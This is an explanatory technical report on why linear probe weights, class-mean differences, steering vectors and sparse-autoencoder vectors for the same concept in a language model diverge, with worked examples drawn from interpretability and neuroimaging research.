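# Why probe, steering and dictionary directions for the same concept diverge

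## What are the five vectors, and how is each obtained?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation (h). Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute, have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. For example, a model's activations on words of praise tend to lie in one direction from its activations on words of abuse. Such a direction can be used to detect the concept or to change what the model does. There are several ways to compute the direction, and they give different vectors. Five common ones are the weights of a linear probe, the difference between class means, the steering vector, and the encoder and decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder.

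### Activations and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns the residual stream, an activation inside the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and writes to the stream by adding its own output. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. The paper reports hints that some neurons do this, because their input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. Individual coordinates have no special status, since the model would behave exactly the same if the whole space were rotated along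 with every matrix that touches it. It therefore makes more sense to look for directions than for individual entries.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so the dot product of (3, 1) and (2, −1) is 6 − 1 = 5. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The dot product is one of many inner products, which are rules that assign lengths and angles to vectors.

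### Activations as sums of features

Nearly all work with concept directions rests on an additive picture:

h ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Here b is a fixed baseline, each d_i is a vector of length 1 that stands for one feature of the text, and f_i is the feature's value, meaning its strength at the current token. With a baseline of (1, 1), a sentiment vector of (0.6, 0.8) and a sentiment value of 5, the activation is (4, 5). Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed the activations of a small language model this way in *Towards Monosemanticity*. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear, so the feature values can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways. They expect trained networks to store features linearly because networks consist largely of linear maps, and a neuron in the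 next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

This is a working assumption with known exceptions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They also describe a case where the result depended on how the feature was defined. Researchers trained linear probes on a model of the board game Othello to tell black stones from white, and the probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a given model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

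An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually orthogonal vectors, so a model that represents more than n features must have some feature vectors that overlap. This is called superposition. The overlap can be small, because the number of almost orthogonal vectors that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. But it still causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature also picks up some of the others.

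*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three vectors of length 1 lie in a plane at 120° to each other, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value 4, the dot products of h with the three vectors are 4, −2 and −2. The last two readings are interference, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, corrects them. But if all three features are active with value 4, the vectors cancel and h = 0, so no method can distinguish this state from one in which no feature is active.

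Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed this in toy networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the trained networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. Once the features were sparse enough, the networks stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The researchers caution that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

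### Reading, writing and erasing

A direction v has three uses. Reading means computing the number v^T h, the dot product of v and h, while leaving the activation alone. Writing means replacing h by h + αv, for some chosen strength α, and letting the model continue from the altered activation. Erasing takes out whatever part of h lies along v:

h − (v^T h / v^T v) v

For h = (4, 2) and v = (1, 1), the fraction is 6/2 = 3. Subtracting (3, 3) leaves (1, −1), whose dot product with v is zero, so a later reading along v gives zero. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into representation reading and representation control, where control includes both writing and erasing.

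### The same concept by each recipe

Sentiment is a convenient running example because Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed several of these vectors for it in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They filled the gaps in a template for one-line film reviews with either approving words (incredible, enjoyed) or disapproving ones (horrible, hated). They then took the residual-stream vector at the adjective in each review to get a set of positive activations and a set of negative ones.

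The rest of this report relies on the mean of each class in these labelled sets and on how the examples scatter around it. If four positive words have the activations (4, 2), (0, 0), (3, 3) and (1, −1), their mean is (2, 1), and their deviations from it are (2, 1), (−2, −1), (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation, here 2.5 for both. The covariance of the two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, here 2. It is positive because the coordinates tend to be high together and low together. The within-class covariance (Σ_W) is the matrix with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances off it. Each deviation is measured from the example's own class mean, and the squares and products are averaged over both classes.

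**The probe vector (w).** A linear probe is a classifier that takes an activation as input. In its usual form, logistic regression, it computes

p(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w^T h + c)))

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant c to minimise the average of −log p(correct label), often with an added penalty on the length of w. Tigges and colleagues left out the constant and scaled w to length 1, since they wanted only its direction. The objective is classification and nothing else. The best weights depend on the scatter within the classes as well as on the class means, and for this reason w generally does not point from one mean to the other. A good score also leaves open whether the model itself makes any use of the information. Shi and colleagues stress this, because even randomly initialised networks make many properties of their input linearly readable.

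**The mean difference (Δμ).** This one needs no training:

Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two classes. If the negative words in the small example average (−1, 0), then Δμ = (2, 1) − (−1, 0) = (3, 1). It describes how far, and which way, the average activation moves when the concept changes. Under the additive picture, if sentiment is the only feature whose average value differs between the two sets, then Δμ is a multiple of the sentiment vector d_i. The method misses any property that leaves the average where it was, for instance one that only widens the spread. It has close relatives. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe a version that takes differences between the activations of paired contrasting inputs and keeps their first principal component, which is the direction along which those differences vary most.

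The **steering vector (δ)** is any vector used to replace h with h + αδ at some layer during generation, to see how the output changes. It is very often Δμ and sometimes the probe vector. Tigges and colleagues added multiples of a sentiment direction at the first layer of a model that was continuing an enthusiastic review. More negative multiples made the sentiment of the completions more negative, and the text did not become entirely incoherent. They were still wary of the method because it can push activations into regions that ordinary text never produces.

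One can also optimise δ directly for behaviour, by searching for the vector that maximises

average of log p(desired continuation | h + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ and r a limit on it. The search runs through all the layers that come after h, so the result depends on what those layers do, whereas Δμ and w depend only on the activations and their labels. Tigges and colleagues used a related procedure, distributed alignment search, that swaps instead of adding. For a vector θ of length 1, it replaces h by h + (θ^T h′ − θ^T h) θ, where h′ comes from a review of the opposite sentiment. Training then adjusts θ until the model's prediction follows the swapped-in sentiment as strongly as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the cosine between their probe vector and mean difference was 0.99, and the cosine of each with the swap-trained direction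 was about 0.87.

**The encoder and decoder vectors (e_i and d_i).** The recipes above all begin with a concept that a researcher has already named and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins with unlabelled activations, usually in the millions or billions, and looks for a dictionary of vectors from which it can rebuild each of them using only a few at a time. For every entry i in the dictionary it computes a latent, which is an estimate of how much of that entry is present, and then adds up the entries:

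f_i(h) = ReLU(e_i^T (h − b) + c_i)

ĥ = b + Σ f_i(h) d_i

The encoder vector e_i and the constant c_i determine when the latent switches on and how high it goes. The decoder vector d_i, again of length 1, is what the latent contributes to the rebuilt activation ĥ. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants together to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i(h)

averaged over the activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises latents for being active, and the number λ sets how much sparsity the training buys at the cost of accuracy. Without the fixed length of d_i the penalty would be easy to dodge, by making the latents tiny and the decoder vectors huge.

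With h = (4, 5) and b = (1, 1) as before, a latent with e_i = (1, 0.5), c_i = −0.5 and d_i = (0.6, 0.8) has e_i^T (h − b) = 3 + 2 = 5. Adding c_i gives an activation of 4.5, so the latent contributes 4.5d_i = (2.7, 3.6) to the reconstruction. If no other latent is active, ĥ = (3.7, 4.6) and the squared error is 0.25. The setup does not require e_i to equal d_i, and in trained SAEs they differ.

The same loss trains both vectors, but it trains the encoder vector to compute a good value for its latent and the decoder vector to help reconstruct the activation. An exact search for the best sparse combination would be more powerful than this one-step encoder, but Bricken and colleagues chose the encoder partly because an exact search might find features that the network itself cannot access. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer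 model. Later designs mostly change the rule for which latents are active. TopK SAEs, for example, keep a fixed number of the largest latents for each input and drop the sparsity penalty.

The latents of an SAE are unlabelled, so after training someone has to find one for sentiment, meaning one that is active on approving words and inactive on others. They can read the texts that activate each latent most, or score all the latents against labelled examples. There may be several candidates or none that fits well. Many researchers prefer the word "latent" to "feature" here because a latent may not match anything the model itself represents.

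The same latent can be used to read, write and erase a concept. Its value f_i(h) gives the reading, and researchers write by adding a multiple of d_i to the activation. Templeton (2026) reports SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that steering with the latents changed the model's behaviour in line with their apparent meanings. In the best-known case, raising the Golden Gate Bridge latent turned the model's output towards the bridge. To erase a concept, Bricken and colleagues subtracted only the latent's own contribution, f_i(h) d_i. Unlike the projection above, this leaves anything else in the activation that lies along d_i unchanged.

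## Why does the best classifier not point from one class mean to the other?

A coordinate can help a linear probe without carrying any information about the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example from brain recording in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor records s + d, where s is the signal of interest and d is a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat. A second sensor records only d. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves s, so the best linear readout has the weights (1, −1). But the difference between the class means is zero for the second sensor, because only the first sensor's average changes with the signal.

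Probes on a neural network's activations behave the same way, and a short formula gives the size of the effect.

### The best weights for two classes

Take two classes of activations with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same within-class covariance Σ_W. The average of a probe's score w^T h differs between the classes by w^T Δμ, and within a class the score has variance w^T Σ_W w. The separation is the first quantity divided by the square root of the second:

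d'(w) = w^T Δμ / √(w^T Σ_W w)

Doubling w doubles both the top and the bottom, so only its direction matters. One can therefore hold w^T Δμ fixed at 1 and look for the w with the smallest variance. At the minimum, the gradient of the variance, 2Σ_W w, has to be a multiple of Δμ. Otherwise some small change to w would lower the variance while leaving w^T Δμ at 1. So Σ_W w ∝ Δμ (the sign ∝ means "is a multiple of"), and multiplying both sides by the inverse matrix Σ_W^-1 gives

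w ∝ Σ_W^-1 Δμ

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced this rule in 1936, and it is usually called linear discriminant analysis. The derivation uses only the means and the covariance, so it holds however the activations in each class are distributed.

If each cloud is also Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, no classifier of any kind does better. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −½(h − μ)^T Σ_W^-1 (h − μ) plus a constant. Subtracting the negative class's logarithm from the positive one's cancels the term that is quadratic in h, since both classes share Σ_W. What remains is linear:

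log [p(positive | h) / p(negative | h)] = Δμ^T Σ_W^-1 h + constant

Logistic regression assumes this form, with w^T h + c on the right-hand side. Given unlimited data from two such classes, it therefore returns w = Σ_W^-1 Δμ, with the correct length and direction.

The probe and the mean difference point the same way only if Σ_W^-1 Δμ is a multiple of Δμ. This requires Δμ to be an eigenvector of Σ_W, a vector that Σ_W stretches or shrinks but does not turn. If the activations spread equally in all directions, every vector is an eigenvector. Otherwise, Δμ has to lie along one of the main axes of the activation cloud. The four approving words in the previous section had variances of 2.5 and a covariance of 2, and Δμ was (3, 1). If the disapproving words scatter in the same way, w ∝ (11, −7), whose cosine with Δμ is 0.63. The second weight is negative even though approving words have the higher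 average on the second coordinate. If Δμ had been (1, 1), the long axis of that cloud, the two vectors would have pointed the same way.

Some papers still assume that the two directions agree. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies how models represent relations such as "above" and "below", treats probe directions as approximations to differences between class means. This is safe only if the scatter meets the condition above or something else, such as a heavy penalty on the probe's weights, keeps the probe close to Δμ.

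### A channel with no information and twice the weight

The main example of Haufe and colleagues has two Gaussian classes measured in two channels. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so Δμ = (3, 0) and channel 2 has the same average in both classes. The shared covariance is

Σ_W = [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]

The within-class covariance matrix [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]] has determinant 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so its inverse is [[0.15, 0.30], [0.30, 1.02]] / 0.063. Multiplying the inverse by Δμ = (3, 0) gives the direction of the best classifier, (0.45, 0.90) / 0.063 ≈ (7.1, 14.3). The classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, although the class means differ only in channel 1. Its cosine with Δμ is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, an angle of about 63°.

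The reason lies in the covariance of −0.30. When channel 1 happens to read high for reasons unrelated to the class, channel 2 tends to read low, and adding some of channel 2 cancels part of that accident. If channel 1 has weight 1 and channel 2 has weight k, the variance of the score within a class is

1.02 − 0.60k + 0.15k²

This is 1.02 at k = 0, falls to 0.42 at k = 2 and rises to 0.57 at k = 3. The gap between the class averages is 3 for every k, because channel 2 adds nothing to it.

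| Direction | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | d' | Errors with the cutoff halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along Δμ | 3 | 1.01 | 2.97 | 6.9% |
| (0, 1), channel 2 alone | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 50% |
| (1, 2), along w | 3 | 0.65 | 4.63 | 1.0% |

Channel 2 has the largest weight but no class information, so a large weight doesn't show where the class information is. The weights are still correct for classification, and using channel 1 alone would produce almost seven times as many errors.

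### Filters, patterns and the way back

The step from Δμ to w can be reversed. Since w = Σ_W^-1 Δμ, multiplying by Σ_W returns Δμ. The total covariance Σ_h, which measures deviations from the overall mean and takes no account of labels, works as well. If a share π of the examples is positive, then

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π) Δμ Δμ^T

where the added matrix records the scatter that comes from the gap between the two means. Multiplying by w gives

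Σ_h w = Δμ + π(1 − π)(Δμ^T w) Δμ

Both terms are multiples of Δμ, so Σ_h w ∝ Δμ. In the two-channel example with classes of equal size, Σ_h = [[3.27, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]. Multiplying it by w = (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which is zero on channel 2 even though w has its larger weight there.

Entry j of Σ_h w is the covariance between coordinate j and the probe's score, so it measures how much that coordinate changes as the score changes. Channel 2 has weight 2 in the score, which contributes 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 to its covariance with the score. Its covariance with channel 1 contributes −0.30, so the total is zero.

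Haufe and colleagues call w a filter and Σ_h w, divided by the variance of the score, a pattern. A filter states how to combine the channels in order to extract a signal. A pattern states how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in each channel. They prove that for any linear readout there is exactly one pattern a for which

h = a (w^T h) + remainder

with a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score (all quantities measured from their means). The equation describes how the data arise from the signal, so they call it a forward model, and a classifier, which runs from data to signal, a backward model. The filter has two jobs, amplifying the signal and suppressing everything else, and its weights mix the two in a way that nobody can undo by inspecting them. It can even happen that a weight has the opposite sign to the channel's true relation with the signal, as in the sentiment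 example above.

They illustrate the choice with two users of the same brain recordings. A surgeon who wants to avoid cutting tissue that supports a mental function needs the pattern, because going by the filter could lead the surgeon to spare unrelated tissue and remove tissue that supports the function. An engineer building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs the filter, because the aim is to decode the patient's intention with as few errors as possible, wherever the information comes from. One can also build a filter from a pattern. If an earlier recording has established the pattern a, and the noise in a new recording is different, the filter Σ_h^-1 a, computed with the new covariance, extracts the same signal from the new data.

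How much this matters depends on the noise. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, mixing 10% signal, 60% of a single strong distractor and 30% random noise. They then correlated the weights of several classifiers with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for plain logistic regression, and 0.65 and 0.76 for the two versions with penalties on the weights. Multiplying the weights by the covariance raised all the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. The original weights were consistently large in a corner of the grid where only the distractor was present.

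The correct answer isn't known for real data, so the researchers used physics as a check. Electrical activity at a single spot in the brain produces a smooth, predictable distribution of voltage over the scalp. They extracted five rhythms from the scalp recording of a man resting with his eyes closed, and tried to explain the pattern and the filter for each rhythm by a single source in the brain. The patterns matched such a source with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, while the filters reached only 0.27 to 0.56.

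The same relation holds closely for language-model probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests it on 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe takes an activation from the model's written-out reasoning and predicts whether copying it into a run without such reasoning will yield the right answer. The median cosine between Σ_h w and Δμ was 0.99 in both models, while the median cosine between the weights w and Σ_h w was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The weights also changed more than the mean difference when the researchers trained on different questions. Among five retrained versions, the least similar pair of weights had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference.

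The relation survived here even though these probes had a penalty on their weights. Haufe and colleagues note that with a penalty, the pattern is no longer exactly proportional to Δμ. The formula allows any positive cosine between probe and mean difference, depending on how Δμ lies relative to the scatter. It is therefore consistent with both the low cosines here and the 0.99 that Tigges and colleagues measured for sentiment in GPT-2 small. They used a short list of adjectives in a fixed template, which scatters very differently from the tokens of thousands of reasoning traces.

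### A truth direction and a feature that overlaps it

In a language model, much of the scatter within a class comes from other features, so it has structure. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes the simplest case. The paper looks for a direction in the LLaMA-2 models that separates true from false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. Suppose truth shifts the activation along a vector θ_t, and a second feature, unrelated to truth, shifts it along θ_f. Suppose also that the two vectors are not at right angles, as is usual under superposition.

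The second feature has the same average among true and false statements, so it drops out of the mean difference, and Δμ points along θ_t. Logistic regression gives a different answer. Since θ_f overlaps θ_t, a readout along θ_t also picks up the second feature, and tilting the weights away from θ_f reduces this interference. The size of the tilt follows from the formula. Let θ_t and θ_f have length 1, let the second feature have variance τ², and let everything else scatter with variance σ² in every direction. Then

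w ∝ θ_t − [τ² / (σ² + τ²)] (θ_f^T θ_t) θ_f

With θ_t = (1, 0), θ_f = (0.6, 0.8), σ² = 1 and τ² = 9, the bracket is 0.9 and the overlap is 0.6, so w ∝ (0.68, −0.43). Its cosine with the truth direction is 0.84. If the second feature varies even more, w approaches the part of θ_t that is orthogonal to θ_f. In that limit the second feature does not affect the readout, but the readout also responds less to truth. If the second feature never varies in the dataset, the bracket is zero and w = θ_t. The best probe therefore depends on which other features vary in the dataset, while Δμ does not change as long as those features are unrelated to the label.

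Marks and Tegmark call a probe that scores activations by Δμ^T h a mass-mean probe. For data from the same source as the training set they correct it:

score = Δμ^T Σ_W^-1 h

Mass-mean probing treats Δμ, the difference between the class means, as the candidate for the truth direction, and uses Σ_W^-1 Δμ, as in Fisher's rule, to draw the boundary between classes. When statements differ in kind from the training set, each one is scored with Δμ alone, because the covariance describes the scatter of one dataset and may be wrong for another. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, mass-mean probes generalized to new kinds of statement about as well as logistic regression, but in the 7-billion model they did worse. In most conditions, adding the mean difference to activations changed the models' judgements more than adding the logistic direction.

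Whitening explains why the best classifier includes the factor Σ_W^-1. It multiplies every activation by Σ_W^-1/2, which makes the within-class scatter equal in all directions. In these new coordinates, the best classifier points from one class mean to the other. Converting that classifier back to the original coordinates multiplies the difference between the original class means by Σ_W^-1.

A researcher who wants a single vector to stand for a concept can use the probe direction, the mean difference, or a direction between them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a technique called continuum regression, in which one adjustable parameter moves the direction between the two. Results on Waterbirds, an image set in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, improved steadily as the direction moved from the probe towards the mean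 difference. The paper takes this as support for using the mean difference when the aim is to specify a concept.

To see how much of a probe comes from correlations between coordinates, one can shuffle each coordinate's values separately among the examples within each class. Example 1 might end up with the first coordinate of example 17 and the second coordinate of example 5. This preserves every class mean and variance but removes the correlations within classes, apart from those that arise by chance. A probe trained on the shuffled data has no correlated noise to cancel, so in the two-channel example it puts no weight on channel 2 and points along Δμ.

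Shuffling sets the off-diagonal entries of Σ_W to zero but leaves the variances on the diagonal, so the shuffled probe generally does not point along Δμ. Each weight becomes Δμ_j / σ_j², where σ_j² is the variance of coordinate j. If Δμ = (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 4, the shuffled probe points along (1, 0.25). It points along Δμ when all the coordinates whose means differ between the classes have the same variance. The result also depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the space changes which correlations shuffling removes. This is a problem in the residual stream, whose axes have no special status. Computing the mean difference directly is easier, and the shuffled probe is more useful as a diagnostic, for instance to measure how much the correlations contributed to accuracy.

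### How often the difference matters in practice

Researchers who study image classifiers have for years used probe weights as concept directions, which they call concept activation vectors. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proposed a pattern-based version that predicts each coordinate of the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation. With two classes, the resulting direction is the difference between the class means.

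They compared the pattern-based vector with the classifier weights in image networks by planting concepts, such as a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a set of skin photographs. They produced the same picture with and without the concept, measured how the activation shifted, and used that shift as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three datasets with planted concepts, the pattern-based vector had the higher cosine with this shift. The classifier weights separated the two sets of images better, as the theory predicts. However, the test favours the pattern-based vector, because when two sets of images differ only in the concept, their mean difference is the average of the shifts used as the true direction.

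Putting the vectors to use provides a less circular test. One use is to add a penalty during further training so that the network stops relying on a given direction. In the original VGG16, the timestamp accounted for 62% of the relevance that an attribution method assigned to regions of the image. After correction with various classifier weights, the share was still 54 to 60%, but with the pattern-based vector it fell to 26%. In ResNet18, the share barely changed with any vector. There the pattern-based correction raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.73 on pictures that all had a timestamp, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.76 on clean pictures. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present.

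The units of measurement also affect how closely the two vectors align. Multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the mean difference Δμ by 1,000 but divides its weight in the best classifier by 1,000. The classifications stay the same, but the vectors are less aligned. In the two-channel example, measuring channel 1 in units ten times smaller would cut the cosine from 0.45 to 0.05, while d' would stay at 4.63. In Pahde and colleagues' experiments, standardising the coordinates before training brought the classifier weights closer to the planted concept, though never as close as the mean difference.

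Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, found that classifier weights mislead less often than the constructed examples of Haufe and colleagues suggest. They took a recording from electrodes on the brain of one resting epilepsy patient, divided it into trials of two imaginary conditions, and added an artificial signal to one condition. The signal went into between 2 and 38 of the 38 usable channels, at strengths from 1 to 8 times the noise. They then trained classifiers and checked whether the channels with the largest weights were the ones with the added signal. When the signal was weak, channels without it received some weight but rarely ranked in the top ten, and with strong signals these false positives disappeared. Channel-by-channel tests, which many researchers treat as the reference, produced false positives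 when the signal was strong.

The formula alone does not predict this improvement, because tripling Δμ triples Σ_W^-1 Δμ without changing its direction. The type of classifier probably explains it. One of the two classifiers they used was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest examples. Once the classes are far apart compared with their scatter, that boundary is nearly perpendicular to Δμ, whatever the shape of the scatter. They also found that the SVM weights matched the added signal best when it was spread over many channels, but they report that in real recordings of this kind often only 2 to 20% of channels respond to a given condition. They did not vary the correlations between channels, which turn the best classifier away from the mean difference.

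## What does the angle between a probe and a steering vector mean?

The mean difference Δμ, the steering vector δ and an SAE's decoder vector d_i are displacements, or changes one can add to an activation. The probe vector w and the encoder vector e_i are readouts, or rules that turn an activation into a single number. We can write both as lists of d numbers, where d is the dimension of the activation space, and compute a cosine between them. But a change of units affects displacements and readouts in opposite ways, as it did with Δμ and w in the previous section.

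A probe and a steering vector differ in the same way as a price list and a shopping basket. The bill is the same whether the shop weighs flour in grams or kilograms, but the angle between the price list and the basket, written as vectors, depends on the unit.

### How each kind of vector changes with the coordinates

Suppose a researcher rewrites every activation as h' = Ah, where A is any matrix that has an inverse. A displacement v is a difference between two activations, so it becomes Av. A readout has to give the same number as before for the same activation, so its new weights must satisfy w'^T A h = w^T h for every h. The two rules are therefore

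v' = Av and w' = A^-T w

where A^-T is the inverse of the transpose of A. The product w'^T v' equals w^T v, because the matrices cancel, but the cosine between the two vectors generally changes.

In the two-channel example from the previous section, Δμ was (3, 0) and the best classifier w pointed along (1, 2), so the cosine between them was 0.45. Measuring channel 2 in units ten times smaller multiplies its readings by 10. Δμ stays at (3, 0), because the classes have the same average on channel 2, and w becomes (1, 0.2). The cosine rises to 0.98, but every example keeps the same score and classification. In the previous section, smaller units for channel 1 lowered the cosine to 0.05. We can get any cosine between 0 and 1 by changing the units.

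Whitening gives exactly 1, since in whitened coordinates the best classifier points from one class mean to the other.

### What an inner product adds

Every inner product has the form u^T M v for some matrix M, and the ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity. Once M is fixed, each readout w has a matching displacement v, the one for which v^T M h = w^T h for every h. Solving for it gives

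v = M^-1 w

This conversion is easy to overlook with the ordinary dot product because v then has the same entries as w. With M = Σ_W^-1, the matching displacement is Σ_W w, which for the best classifier is Δμ. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on the choice of inner product, and researchers usually use the ordinary dot product. The next section covers inner products derived from the model itself, such as the causal inner product.

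Under the ordinary dot product, the angle between Δμ and the best classifier depends on how unevenly the activations scatter. Let κ be the largest within-class variance along any direction divided by the smallest. The cosine is then at least 2√κ / (1 + κ). In the two-channel example, the variances along the long and short axes of the cloud are 1.11 and 0.057, so κ is about 20 and the minimum cosine is 0.43. The actual cosine is 0.45, close to this minimum. If κ is 10,000, the cosine can be as low as 0.02.

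Language models probably have a large κ. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports activations with 8,192 coordinates whose variance lies mostly in fewer than 100 dimensions. A low cosine between a probe and a mean difference is therefore expected even when both come from the same labelled examples, so it is only weak evidence that they represent different concepts.

### Which quantities need an inner product?

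*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates merely redescribe that representation. The paper considers three nested groups of changes. A quantity that stays the same under a larger group supports a stronger claim, because it depends on fewer choices.

| Allowed changes | Form | Quantities that stay the same |
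|---|---|---|
| Affine | any invertible matrix, plus a shift | rank, the span of a set of vectors, whether one subspace contains another |
| Similarity | a rotation or reflection and one overall scale, plus a shift | cosines, leading principal components, nearest neighbours |
| Isometry | a rotation or reflection, plus a shift | lengths, distances, steering strength, SAE reconstruction error |

The mean difference Δμ is defined without an inner product, because an affine change of coordinates x → Ax + b sends it to AΔμ. A cosine between Δμ and another direction depends on the inner product, so it is well defined only if coordinate changes are limited to similarities (rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and translations).

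Yao and colleagues also prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts readouts into displacements consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates is the one that always returns zero. A two-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the rule assigns the readout w = (1, 0) the displacement (a, b). The change of coordinates that sends (x, y) to (x, x + y) leaves w unchanged, so the rule must return (a, b) again. But the same change turns the displacement into (a, a + b), and the two must be equal, so a = 0. Doubling the second coordinate also leaves w unchanged and turns (0, b) into (0, 2b), so b = 0. Multiplying by Σ_W avoids this result because it uses the covariance of the data as well as w, and the covariance changes with the coordinates.

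Several standard methods rely on an inner product without mentioning it:

- **PCA** (principal component analysis) ranks directions by variance. In the two-channel example, the first principal component of the within-class scatter lies mostly along channel 1. Measuring channel 2 in units ten times smaller raises its variance from 0.15 to 15, and the first component then lies mostly along channel 2.
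- **SAE training** minimises the squared length of the reconstruction error. In the first section's example, the second coordinate contributed 64% of the squared error. With that coordinate in units ten times smaller, it contributes over 99%. One can transform the encoder, decoder and biases so that every latent keeps its value, but the loss stays the same for all errors only if A is a rotation or reflection. Training on the rescaled activations could therefore produce a different dictionary.
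- **Regularised probes** pay a penalty for the length of w. The weights (1, 2) have squared length 5, and the equivalent weights (1, 0.2) have squared length 1.04. The same classifier is cheaper in the second set of units, so the fitted probe depends on the units. Logistic regression without a penalty finds the same classifier in both.

Neither the cosine between a probe vector and a steering vector nor the probe vector's length determines how much of the probe vector to add when steering. If all activations double, displacements double too, but probe weights halve and the cosine stays the same. Inference-time intervention, a steering method Yao and colleagues discuss, partly solves this problem. It scales the chosen direction to length 1 and multiplies it by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so the added vector grows with the activations.

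### Does the residual stream have a natural dot product?

Some changes to a network's weights alter its activations but not its outputs. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that varies under such a change is a property of the particular weights, not of the function the network computes. We can therefore test the ordinary dot product in the residual stream by checking whether it varies under these changes.

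In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) argue that because layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly, one could transform the stream by any invertible matrix A and adjust the other matrices to compensate. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to steering. If the next layer's weights change to match, adding Av to the transformed activations has the same effect as adding v to the original ones. If every invertible matrix were allowed, the ordinary cosine would be arbitrary.

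*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) demonstrated this on small image classifiers by inserting an invertible matrix before the final layer and its inverse into that layer's weights. The predictions stayed the same, but about 28% of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed. The final layer was linear, so its weights could cancel any such matrix.

In a transformer, normalisation layers rule out most of these matrices. RMSNorm, a common type, divides each activation by the root mean square of its coordinates. It turns (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3) into about (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (1, 1). Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 before normalising gives about (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0.14, 1.41) instead. To compensate, the next weight matrix would have to leave the first two vectors unchanged and turn the third into (1, 1). No matrix can do this,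 because one that leaves the first two unchanged leaves every vector unchanged.

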